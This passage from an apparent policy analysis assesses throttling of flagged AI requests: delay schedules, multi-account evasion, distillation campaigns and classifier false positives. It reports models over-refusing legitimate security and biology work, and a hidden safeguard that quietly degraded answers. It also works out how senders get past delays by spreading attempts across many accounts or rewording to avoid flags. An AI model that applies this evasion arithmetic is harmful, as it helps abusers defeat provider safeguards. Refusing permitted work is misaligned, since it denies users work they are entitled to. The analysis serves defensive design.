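The doubling schedule improves on the linear one by being much milder after a few flags and much stricter after many. But a low cap removes its long-term advantage. If the provider caps the delay at 24 hours, a sender can make about 374 flagged attempts in a year, more than twice as many as under the uncapped linear schedule.

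Stepped schedules are easier to explain. A provider can tell users that the first three flags have no effect, and staff can easily see why an account has to wait. The drawback is that the delay can jump sharply with a single flag, even if that flag is a false positive. In the example, the seventh flag raises the delay from one hour to more than eleven. An attacker who knows the steps can also stop after the first three flags and wait for them to decay.

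The choice matters less for a provider that intends to block accounts after 10 or 20 flags, because the differences in the last column arise only if the provider lets a user continue for months.

### The steps AI developers publish

OpenAI's stepped process for GPT-5 does not specify delay lengths. It starts with errors and a warning email, and an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests loses access, usually after seven days.

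The seven days give the organisation time to fix the problem, for example by finding who sent the requests and closing their account. OpenAI does not say how many attempts it will tolerate during the week. Under an uncapped schedule that starts at one second and doubles, an account could make 20 flagged attempts in that time.

For individual users, the steps go from delayed streaming to a complete block, and the company says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. An exponential schedule would add many small steps between delayed streaming and the block.

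When OpenAI temporarily limits a customer's access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity, customers who think this is a mistake can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends. The seven days seem to be the length of the suspension, whereas in the GPT-5 process the week comes before the loss of access. OpenAI doesn't say how much suspicious activity triggers the limit. Under its general process for accounts, OpenAI also issues warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, but it gives no formula for how long a suspension lasts.

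Google says it may email developers who break its rules, temporarily limit their use of its models, temporarily suspend their access, or, as a last resort, permanently close their accounts. The temporary limits are the closest to throttling, but Google doesn't say how strict they are or how long they last.

Microsoft also uses temporary blocks. On the company's support forum, Varshney (2026), a Microsoft moderator, told a customer that the abuse detection system had blocked their Azure OpenAI resource. Repeated or very frequent requests can cause such a block, as can activity that triggers safety checks. Microsoft says it may suspend or terminate access for customers whose abuse is severe or recurring.

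None of these enforcement pages from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft contains an exponential schedule for flagged content. Other developers may publish one, and any of these three may use one without disclosing it. A provider may want to keep the numbers private because a sender who knew how the delay decays over time could work out exactly how long to wait between attempts.

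## Does waiting stop people who are patient or use many accounts?

Waiting deters a sender only if the inconvenience outweighs the value of another attempt. A delay is little trouble for someone who can leave a program running overnight, and a sender with many accounts can wait out the delays on all of them at the same time.

### When a wait costs more than it is worth

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) sets out when a wait deters someone. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI tools let people submit documents faster than reviewers can read them properly. Naito proposes that anyone who exceeds a normal allowance should have to wait before their next submission joins the review queue. No institution has tried the design, and Naito's simulations use assumed numbers.

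In this model, a person goes ahead with a submission if

π > c₀ + wTk + κ

where π is the expected payoff, c₀ the cost of preparing the submission, w the hourly cost of the person who waits, T the basic waiting time in hours, k a multiplier for unusually large submissions, and κ the cost of organising the wait, for instance by hiring someone to do it.

Naito gives an example with a payoff of 10,000, an hourly cost of 30 and a multiplier of 2, ignoring the other costs. To deter this person, the basic wait would have to exceed about 167 hours (10,000 divided by 60). The multiplier doubles that to about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. For a submission worth only 50, a basic wait of 50 minutes would be enough. Waiting therefore deters people who send many low-value submissions, but a valuable submission is worth almost any wait that an institution could reasonably impose.

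The condition also applies to flagged requests, except that each attempt is worth only a fraction of the answer's value, because most attempts to obtain a harmful answer fail. If one attempt in 200 works and the answer is worth 10,000 to the sender, each attempt is worth 50. If waiting costs the sender 30 an hour, the sender should accept a wait of up to 100 minutes for another try.

The next table applies this to a schedule that starts at one second and doubles with each flag, without a cap. It assumes that senders sit through every delay, know their odds and spend no time on rewording:

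| Value of the answer | Value of one attempt | Longest wait worth accepting | Attempts before giving up | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 minute | 7 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 minutes | 11 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 minutes | 14 | 6.8% |

A sender who values an answer a hundred times as much makes only twice as many attempts, because the delays grow so quickly. Capping the delays removes this limit for the most determined senders. If no delay exceeds one hour, a sender loses at most 30 by waiting for each attempt, so one who values each attempt at 50 never has a reason to stop.

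### Patient senders

Naito's design makes a person wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. An idle delay on an AI service doesn't require anyone to be present. The sender can start a request, go to bed and read the answer in the morning, so an hour of delay might cost them 1 instead of 30.

Without a cap on the delay, patience doesn't help a sender much. A sender who values an attempt 50 times as much as avoiding an hour's wait will accept delays of up to 50 hours. They make 19 attempts instead of 14, over about three days, and their chance of success rises from 6.8% to 9.1%. Each doubling of the longest wait they will accept gains them only one more attempt.

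If the delay is capped at one hour, a patient sender can still make 24 attempts a day and reach 200 in about eight days. Someone who has spent months planning a crime would probably not abandon it over an eight-day wait.

A delay can still stop patient people who have a deadline. A criminal who wants to exploit a software flaw before its maker fixes it may lose the chance during those eight days, even though waiting takes no effort. How much a delay hinders a sender therefore depends on their deadline as well as on the value of their time.

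### A thousand attempts on a hundred accounts

A delay schedule counts flags for each account separately. If a sender has several accounts, each one starts at the shortest delay and all the delays run at once. Here is the time needed for 1,000 flagged attempts under the one-second doubling schedule with a one-hour cap, including the delay after the last attempt:

| Accounts | Flags per account | Time for 1,000 attempts |
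|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 41 days |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 100 | 10 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 second |

When a sender splits 1,000 attempts evenly across 100 accounts, each account's ten delays add up to 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If one attempt in 200 works, the sender has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Limiting each account to one open request at a time doesn't change this, because the limit applies to each account separately.

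Extra accounts weaken an exponential schedule more than a constant delay. With a constant delay of one hour, 100 accounts would need ten hours for 1,000 attempts, a hundredth of the time one account would need. With the doubling schedule, they would need less than a three-thousandth of one account's time. This is because the schedule keeps the first few delays short to avoid punishing harmless users, and a sender with 100 accounts gets those short delays on every account.

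Starting with a longer delay would help somewhat. If the first delay were one minute instead of one second, and the cap were high enough never to apply, the 100 accounts would need 17 hours. But every harmless user flagged once by mistake would wait a minute.

### Proof-of-work

Engineers faced a similar problem with spam. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can profit even if hardly anyone responds. Proof-of-work was a proposal to make bulk email require much more computing. Before a mail server accepts a message, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes time to solve but almost none to check. Each message requires a small amount of computing but no payment.

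Naito mentions the main objection, which is that a puzzle easy enough for legitimate senders does little to slow an attacker with more computing power. If a puzzle takes an ordinary computer ten seconds, somebody who sends 20 emails a day would hardly notice it, but a spammer with 1,000 such computers could still send 8.6 million a day. To limit the spammer to 10,000 a day, the puzzle would have to take 2.4 hours, and the ordinary user would need two days to send their 20 emails.

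An idle delay has the same weakness, but people exploit it with extra accounts instead of extra computers. A faster computer doesn't shorten a one-hour delay, which is an advantage over proof-of-work. But opening another account may cost even less than buying another computer.

Tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, such as reading distorted letters, were another way to make each message or account take effort. Naito notes that programs now commonly get past them.

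### Tying the cost to a person

Naito's answer is to charge for something that neither computers nor accounts can multiply. The paper lists four requirements for any process that lets people exceed their allowance:

- It must not judge the content of submissions.
- It must not use up reviewers' time in proportion to the number of submissions.
- Each submission must cost some of a verified person's time.
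- Each submission must carry its own cost, so that no single action or payment can clear several at once.

The third requirement deals with people who create or borrow accounts. It also rules out fees, because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours in their day. A fee high enough to discourage a rich company would exclude many others. The fourth requirement prevents someone from making an effort once, for example by passing an identity check, and then submitting unlimited AI-written documents.

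The doubling schedule meets neither of these requirements once a sender has many accounts. In the example with 100 accounts, the delays add up to 28 hours, but they run at the same time and end within 17 minutes. At Naito's hourly rate of 30, paying one person to wait through them would cost about 9. If a verified person had to wait through each delay separately, the same 1,000 attempts would cost about 850.

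People can still pay others to wait for them under Naito's rules. Hiring more people shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the total cost, since each person spends their own hours waiting. An organisation that values an answer at 10,000 would pay 850 to be almost certain of getting it.

Naito also points out that a limit fails without identity checks, because people open more accounts, and that identity checks alone let a verified person submit as much as they like. In 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a limit of two submissions per person per month.

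A delay that depends on flags cannot meet Naito's first requirement, because a flag is a judgement about content. The requirement exists because automated judges make mistakes and people can adapt their wording to them, and both problems apply to AI services too. A provider could avoid these problems by slowing every request equally, but it would lose the main advantage of flags, which is that most users never notice the delays.

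### Linking accounts to people

If a provider can tell that 100 accounts belong to one sender, it can add up their flags and apply the delay that a single account would get. Linking only some of the accounts may not be enough. If the provider links 90, the other ten can still make 100 attempts in 17 minutes, which gives the sender a 39% chance of success.

Linking accounts is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, where the provider depends on safety identifiers to tell users apart. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to create one by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID instead.

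This kind of identifier is tied to an email address or a session rather than a person, so someone with two email addresses could have two identifiers in the same app. OpenAI doesn't require developers to use these identifiers, and it tells them that blocking a user will only be effective if they have "controls in place to prevent blocked users from opening a new account". The developer chooses the controls.

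Linking matters for detection as well as for delays. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. A standard classifier scored 0.60 at recognising these questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for more obvious attacks. A delay schedule would do little against these attackers because most of their questions would never produce a flag.

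Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of single requests. Their system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each simulated user's history, and a language model decided from these whether the user was trying to do harm. The scores for split-up tasks improved:

| Model used as detector | Each request alone | With the user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
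| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, presumably because it was better at recognizing how the requests fitted together. But all the detectors flagged many more harmless users when harmful requests made up only a small part of the attackers' histories.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that judging users this way assumes the provider can link all of a user's requests, even across separate sessions. If a sender's 30 most suspicious requests came from 30 unconnected accounts, each account's history would contain only one of them, and the detector would be back to evaluating each request separately.

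### A test with one account and with several

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well account limits work when an attacker has several accounts. The attack aims to overload a server, not to obtain harmful content. Its prompts make a model recheck its reasoning for thousands of extra tokens, which ties up the server and slows the service for everyone.

The researchers ran a small model on their own server and sent it a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. One request in ten was an attack, and the rest came from 200 harmless accounts. The attacker had up to 20 accounts. The paper calls one of the defences "account-level throttling", but the description suggests a temporary block, in which an account loses access for ten minutes after three very long answers in a row.

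| Situation | Running requests | Chip memory in use | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Throttling, attacker uses one account | 10.2 | 10.5% | 42.1 ms | 55.1 |
| Throttling, attacker uses several accounts | 14.3 | 14.1% | 43.8 ms | 52.7 |

The first column of figures gives the number of requests the server was working on at once. The second shows how much of the chip's working memory for ongoing answers was full. The last two show how long users waited for the first piece of text and how fast the rest arrived.

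The attack added about 15 running requests to the normal load. Throttling removed 47% of that increase when the attacker used one account, but only 20% when the attacker used several. This is partly because the attacker sent roughly 100 requests in 50 minutes across 20 accounts, or about five from each. A block that starts after an account's third long answer can stop only the last two.

Even with one account, throttling didn't make the service faster for users. Miao and colleagues explain that the server detects a long answer only after it has done the work, so a block comes too late. They give no margins of error, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

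The results on server overload apply only partly to harmful content. Harmful answers are harder to recognise than long ones, so a classifier may miss them. A server also recovers once an overload ends, but whoever receives a dangerous answer can keep it. In both cases, an attacker with more accounts can do more before any one account reaches its limit.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

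The largest documented cases of people using many accounts involve illicit distillation, which means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Much of this traffic went through services that resell access to AI models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one such network, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

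The campaigns grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million in one day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives account numbers for two other companies. All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

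Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little each account had to do on average:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

At the busiest point of the Alibaba campaign, the average account made one request every 100 seconds, too few for Anthropic's ordinary limits to affect it. At 4,000 requests a minute, a single account could in theory make more requests in a day than all the campaign's accounts together made on its busiest day. The operators probably used thousands of accounts to avoid attention and survive bans, not to send more requests.

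A much stricter limit of 100 requests a day for each account would have held the Alibaba operators to about 350,000 requests on their busiest day, almost 90% fewer than they made, unless they had opened more accounts. But it would not have affected Moonshot's average account, and it would have stopped many ordinary programmers before midday.

Anthropic's response focused on finding and preventing such accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists tools that detect coordinated activity across accounts, and stricter verification for educational, research and start-up accounts, which Anthropic considers high-risk. These measures may have helped, but the largest campaign Anthropic has reported took place after it announced them.

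The senders in these cases were companies with money and staff, and they wanted millions of answers. A person who wants one dangerous answer has fewer resources but also needs far fewer accounts. In the doubling example, 100 accounts made success almost certain, and Moonshot's network had more than 50 times that many.

### Who gives up?

Naito's condition suggests that people with little to gain give up first, but it doesn't describe those people very well. Someone who is merely curious might pay 5 for a forbidden answer. If one attempt in 200 works, each attempt is worth 0.025 to them, or three seconds of their time at 30 an hour. Rewording the request takes longer than that, so under the condition they would never try. People who try anyway may enjoy the challenge or overestimate their chances, and either could make them more willing to wait.

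Delays probably work best against impulsive acts. Somebody who angrily asks a chatbot how to hurt a neighbour may lose interest during a ten-minute wait. The same wait is less likely to stop somebody who has already reworded a request fifteen times, because they are no longer acting on impulse and can use the time to think of another wording.

The best evidence of how people respond to a burden on each item comes from patents, where the burden is a fee. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth, a claim being a numbered statement of what the patent protects. Naito cites research showing that after the office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants avoided fees by filing fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection.

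People who send flagged requests could adapt in the same way. If delays lead them to use wording that the classifier misses, the number of flags will fall, but the number of harmful answers may not. A provider that judged its delays by the number of flags would still conclude that the delays worked.

A sender may also move to an easier target. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, but gave up because its defences were harder to overcome, and then turned to the less capable Opus 4.6. The better safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from copying Claude.

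A provider can't tell from one account's record whether a delay has worked. An account that stops sending requests after a one-hour delay may belong to someone who gave up, switched to another company's model, or is already using a new account. The delay clearly worked only in the first case.

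## What does slowing cost legitimate users and the provider?

Most people delayed by a flag have done nothing wrong. Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier flags many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags one harmless request in 200:

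| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |

About 98% of the flagged requests are harmless. If h is the share of all requests that are harmful and f the false positive rate, the general formula is

harmless share of flags = f × (1 − h) / (f × (1 − h) + recall × h)

Better recall hardly changes the result. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, 98% of the requests it flagged would still be harmless. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% helps more, but about 85% of flagged requests would still be harmless.

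If the provider blocks every flagged request, it refuses about 56 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable for requests about biological weapons, but not for rude jokes. Delaying a harmless request does much less harm than blocking it, because nobody has to correct the mistake afterwards. A user whose request is wrongly blocked has to reword it, appeal or go elsewhere.

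With a 30-second delay, the harmless users in the example still wait about 42 hours in total, and the senders of harmful requests wait 45 minutes. If the provider does nothing during the delay, the 90 harmful requests also get through unless their senders give up. If it instead runs a slower check that wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless requests, about 50 users get no answer and the other 4,950 only wait.

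A mild response to flags can also tempt a provider to flag more requests. Anthropic explains that it can accept more false positives from its small first classifier because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger one. Suppose a provider that delays flagged requests makes its classifier more sensitive, which raises recall to 97% and the false positive rate to 2%. It then delays seven more harmful requests and 15,000 more harmless ones.

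### False positive rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish a false positive rate for everyday use, but some publish the share of traffic they flag. This share is close to the false positive rate when nearly all requests are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. That system's successor, by Cunningham and colleagues, flagged 0.05%. Both systems screen traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

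Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions fall back to a weaker model. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request is probably lower. If sessions average 20 requests and each affected session has one flag, the rate per request is below 0.25%.

The rates are much higher for difficult technical questions:

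| Classifiers | Tested on | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 system | Ordinary traffic | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's 2025 system | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.50% |
| Anthropic's 2025 system | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects | 9% |

The last figure comes from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5.

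An average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to what a specialist experiences. A chemist who asks 20 questions a day like those in GPQA would get about five false flags a day. Under the schedule that starts at one second and doubles, she would reach the one-hour cap in less than three days unless her old flags decayed quickly. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

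Newer classifiers seem to interrupt users less often. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the classifiers for Opus 5 triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's. The card's summary gives no rate. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, says only that the company expects its measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

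Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests a "safety margin". Fixing a weakness can require widening the margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag routine programming and debugging more often.

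Developers may also count fewer false positives than their users would. The Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, because criminals use the same methods. Blocking an honest tester would therefore not count as a false positive.

### Security and biology researchers

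Most evidence about professional users concerns refusals, but it helps show whose requests a delay would affect. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition, all from students defending computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with making a system harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, 18.9% for responding to an attack and none for reading logs.

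Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of failure. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were about 2.7 times as likely to fail, even when the student explained that they were defending a system. A classifier triggered by the same words would slow the students most during an attack, when they have the least time.

Something similar happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, when an AI agent system broke into its computers in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

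A short delay would have been much better for them than a block. If they had sent the log in 170 pieces, one after another, and the service had flagged every piece, a constant 30-second delay would have added 85 minutes. The doubling schedule with a one-hour cap would have added more than six and a half days, which is little better than a refusal during a break-in. That schedule is meant to stop persistent abusers, but it is hardest on professionals with a large, urgent job.

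Developers offer exemptions to people who can show that their work is legitimate, but getting one takes time. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product he works on. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to send identification, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. A ten-second delay would have been a much smaller burden than the application. He also complains that criminals can use models without safeguards.

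Limiting how much people can submit can stop valuable work too. Apple limits how many security flaws a researcher may report and makes them wait 30 days, because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws have flooded its reviewers. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* says that Bynario, an Italian start-up, found a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac but couldn't report it because of the limit. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher allowance, and Apple has since contacted Bynario. Apple's limit applies to reports rather than AI requests, but a rate limit on flagged requests would also treat important and trivial requests alike.

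The narrower classifier that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 mainly helps with everyday health questions and education. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a chemist or a poisoner.

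Such a chemist might gladly wait five minutes for the stronger model's answer. But the provider still wouldn't know which of the two was asking, so the delay could replace switching to a weaker model only if someone used those five minutes to find out.

### How many connections stay open

Every delayed request also occupies part of the provider's system while it waits. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the average number waiting:

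L = λ × W

where L is the number of requests waiting, λ the number that arrive each second and W the average wait in seconds. If 200 flagged requests arrive every second and the provider holds each for 30 seconds, it has 200 × 30 = 6,000 connections open. The number climbs during the first 30 seconds, when requests arrive and none leave. After that, 200 leave every second as another 200 arrive.

With the classifier from the base-rate example, about 5,900 of those connections would belong to harmless users. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce the total number of connections to about 700. A more accurate classifier therefore slows fewer harmless users and uses fewer of the provider's connections.

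A waiting connection uses few resources compared with a running model. If each one took 50 kilobytes of memory, all 6,000 would fit in 300 megabytes. Connection limits and timeouts are more likely to cause trouble. If a customer's software times out after 20 seconds and retries, the provider receives the same request twice and probably flags it twice.

Long delays are a bigger problem because, by Little's law, the number of open connections grows with the average wait, and a few long delays can raise that average a lot. Suppose that of the 200 requests arriving each second, 198 wait 30 seconds and the other two wait an hour. The 198 short delays keep 5,940 connections open, and the two long ones keep 7,200. For delays of more than a minute or so, it makes sense to close the connection with a 429 error and a Retry-After time. The provider then only has to store the time when the account may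 send its next request.

### Waiting before or after the model writes

A delay saves computation only if it comes before the model writes its answer and some senders cancel while they wait. Suppose a provider delays 200 requests a second, one sender in ten cancels, and each answer takes five seconds of a chip's time. If the delay comes first, the model writes 20 fewer answers a second, which frees 100 chips.

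Making the model wait 30 seconds before it starts on a request saves computation only if some users cancel during the wait. If users with harmless requests cancel at the same rate as everyone else, they account for about 98% of the saving, and they leave without an answer.

A check that reads the response can't save the computation used to write it, and the check itself adds more. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computation, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited their practical use. In a later version, a small classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Because the small classifier had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the computation used for checking, so most of that computation went to finding suspicious requests rather than examining them more closely.

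### When one customer's failures slow another

A provider can also slow the wrong people by keeping one record for several customers. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from many customers to several servers running models. When a server fails or reports too many requests, LiteLLM starts a cooldown, during which it briefly stops sending requests to that server. Harmful content doesn't trigger these cooldowns, and all the prompts in the experiments were harmless.

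LiteLLM uses the same cooldown records for all its customers. This is useful when a server has crashed, because after one customer's request fails, the others can avoid that server. But the researchers showed that one customer could also cause cooldowns that kept others from using working servers. Sometimes that customer had only exceeded its own limit, and the server had never received the request. In other cases the server was no longer overloaded, but the cooldown had not yet ended.

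To measure the effect, the researchers let one customer trigger cooldowns, waited until the servers had recovered, and then sent 12 requests from another customer. Over five runs, LiteLLM diverted 54 of the 60 requests to backup servers. When it kept a separate record for each customer, it diverted none. Diversion can do damage, for instance when a customer's rules require its data to stay in one region and the backup server is in another. If there is no permitted backup, the customer gets no answer.

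With the remedy, each customer has to discover an overload for itself, so more requests reach overloaded servers. With 64 customers, the median number of these requests rose from 15 to 209. In normal operation with 16 customers, the median response time rose from 19.35 to 25.10 milliseconds. The records for 1,024 customers took 368 kilobytes of memory instead of 368 bytes, which is still very little.

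Shortening the cooldown from 12 seconds to one second also restored service to the other customers, but it ended the wait just as quickly for the customer who had caused the overload. With separate records, Gao and colleagues could keep that customer waiting while still serving the others.

Delays for flagged requests could go wrong in the same way if, for example, the provider kept one record for everybody on a university's network. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks can cause a similar problem. If an organisation hasn't supplied safety identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation because of suspicious activity that could come from one person.

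If a provider links accounts to catch senders who use many of them, harmless people are more likely to wait because of a stranger's flags. The provider could reduce this risk by linking accounts only on strong evidence, such as a shared payment card, and not on a shared network alone.

### Telling users about the delay

If the provider notifies users that a flag caused the wait, a legitimate user can complain, reword the question or apply for an exemption. But an abuser also learns that the last wording raised a flag, and can try others until the notices stop.

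OpenAI tells users about its additional checks, but its newer notice doesn't reveal the subject of the flags or that a record of them exists. The older notice, which OpenAI says some apps may still show, describes a user's conversations as having "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

Users can report a mistake with a thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately end the checks on their account. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a user's legitimate requests, the user can contact its support staff with the time of the request and a short description of the task. The notice makes an appeal possible, but the user may still face delays until the appeal succeeds.

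Anthropic instead tried hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. The safeguard made the model give less effective answers to requests for help developing advanced language models. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as explaining that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

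After a public outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said users would see whenever a flagged request went to a weaker model. It also told Fortune (2026) users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The claim that the hidden version made few mistakes is hard to check, because users who don't know about a safeguard can't report its errors.

Some users notice hidden changes. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (February 2026), a paying OpenAI customer says the model suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that an older model was answering. Users could report mistaken switches to OpenAI, but at first only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice when one happened.

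Both cases involved weaker answers, which are easier to hide than a long wait. An abuser who notices the wait can send the same request from a second account to check whether a flag caused it. A harmless user is less likely to run that test and may spend hours looking for a fault in their own software.

Not telling users about a delay therefore works best when the delay is very short, but such delays hardly slow anyone down. Secrecy also keeps users from reporting the provider's mistakes, of which there are about 5,000 per million requests in the base-rate example. For longer delays, an open notice is better. It can tell users how long they will wait and how to object without identifying the words that raised the flag.

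## Why is throttling a control on the service and not a property of the model?

Throttling affects only the requests that pass through the provider's servers. The delays, the limits and the record of each sender's flagged requests are in the software around the model, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere runs it without them.

### Copying the weights

A safeguard belongs to the model, rather than the service, if it would still work after someone copied the weights to another computer and ran them there with ordinary software.

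| Safeguard | Does it still work on the copy? |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, unless further training weakens them |
| Instructions the provider places before each conversation | No, although the new operator can add the same text |
| Classifiers that read requests and responses | No, they are separate programs |
| Probes that read the model's activations | No, they are separate too, although each one fits a particular model |
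| Delays and rate limits | No |
| Flag counts, bans and identity checks | No |

Refusals remain in a copy of the model because safety training changes the weights. But whoever has the copy can train it further, and even training with no harmful purpose can weaken refusals. In the tests by Latif and colleagues, one branch of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers about twice as often after its last stage of fine-tuning as after its first. Someone who wanted to remove the refusals could choose training examples for that purpose.

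A provider's instructions are part of the service, though they are easy to mistake for part of the model. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions. Someone running a copy of the weights elsewhere would not get that improvement unless they added similar instructions.

Delays leave no trace in the copy, since they never affected the probabilities from which the model picks its words.

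### Open and stolen weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A company that hosts such a model can throttle its own customers, but they can switch to another host or run the model on their own computers. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model when hosted models refused to analyse their attacker's commands, and an attacker could do the same.

Suppose someone runs a model on their own computer, and it takes 30 seconds to answer. They can make 2,880 attempts a day, and if one in 200 works, they will get about 14 harmful answers a day. On a hosted service that limits each account to one flagged attempt an hour, an account would get one harmful answer about every eight days.

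A thief who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the delays the provider's service imposes, if they have enough computing power. A provider that relies on throttling to keep a model's risk low therefore also relies on keeping the weights secret.

A provider can also withdraw a hosted model completely. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It began restoring general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models if their weights had been published.

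### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". AWS (2026) also calls them the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

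A customer who asks Fable 5.1 to build a software exploit will usually get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic checks requests in two stages, first with a probe and then with a larger classifier, and on most interfaces it sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

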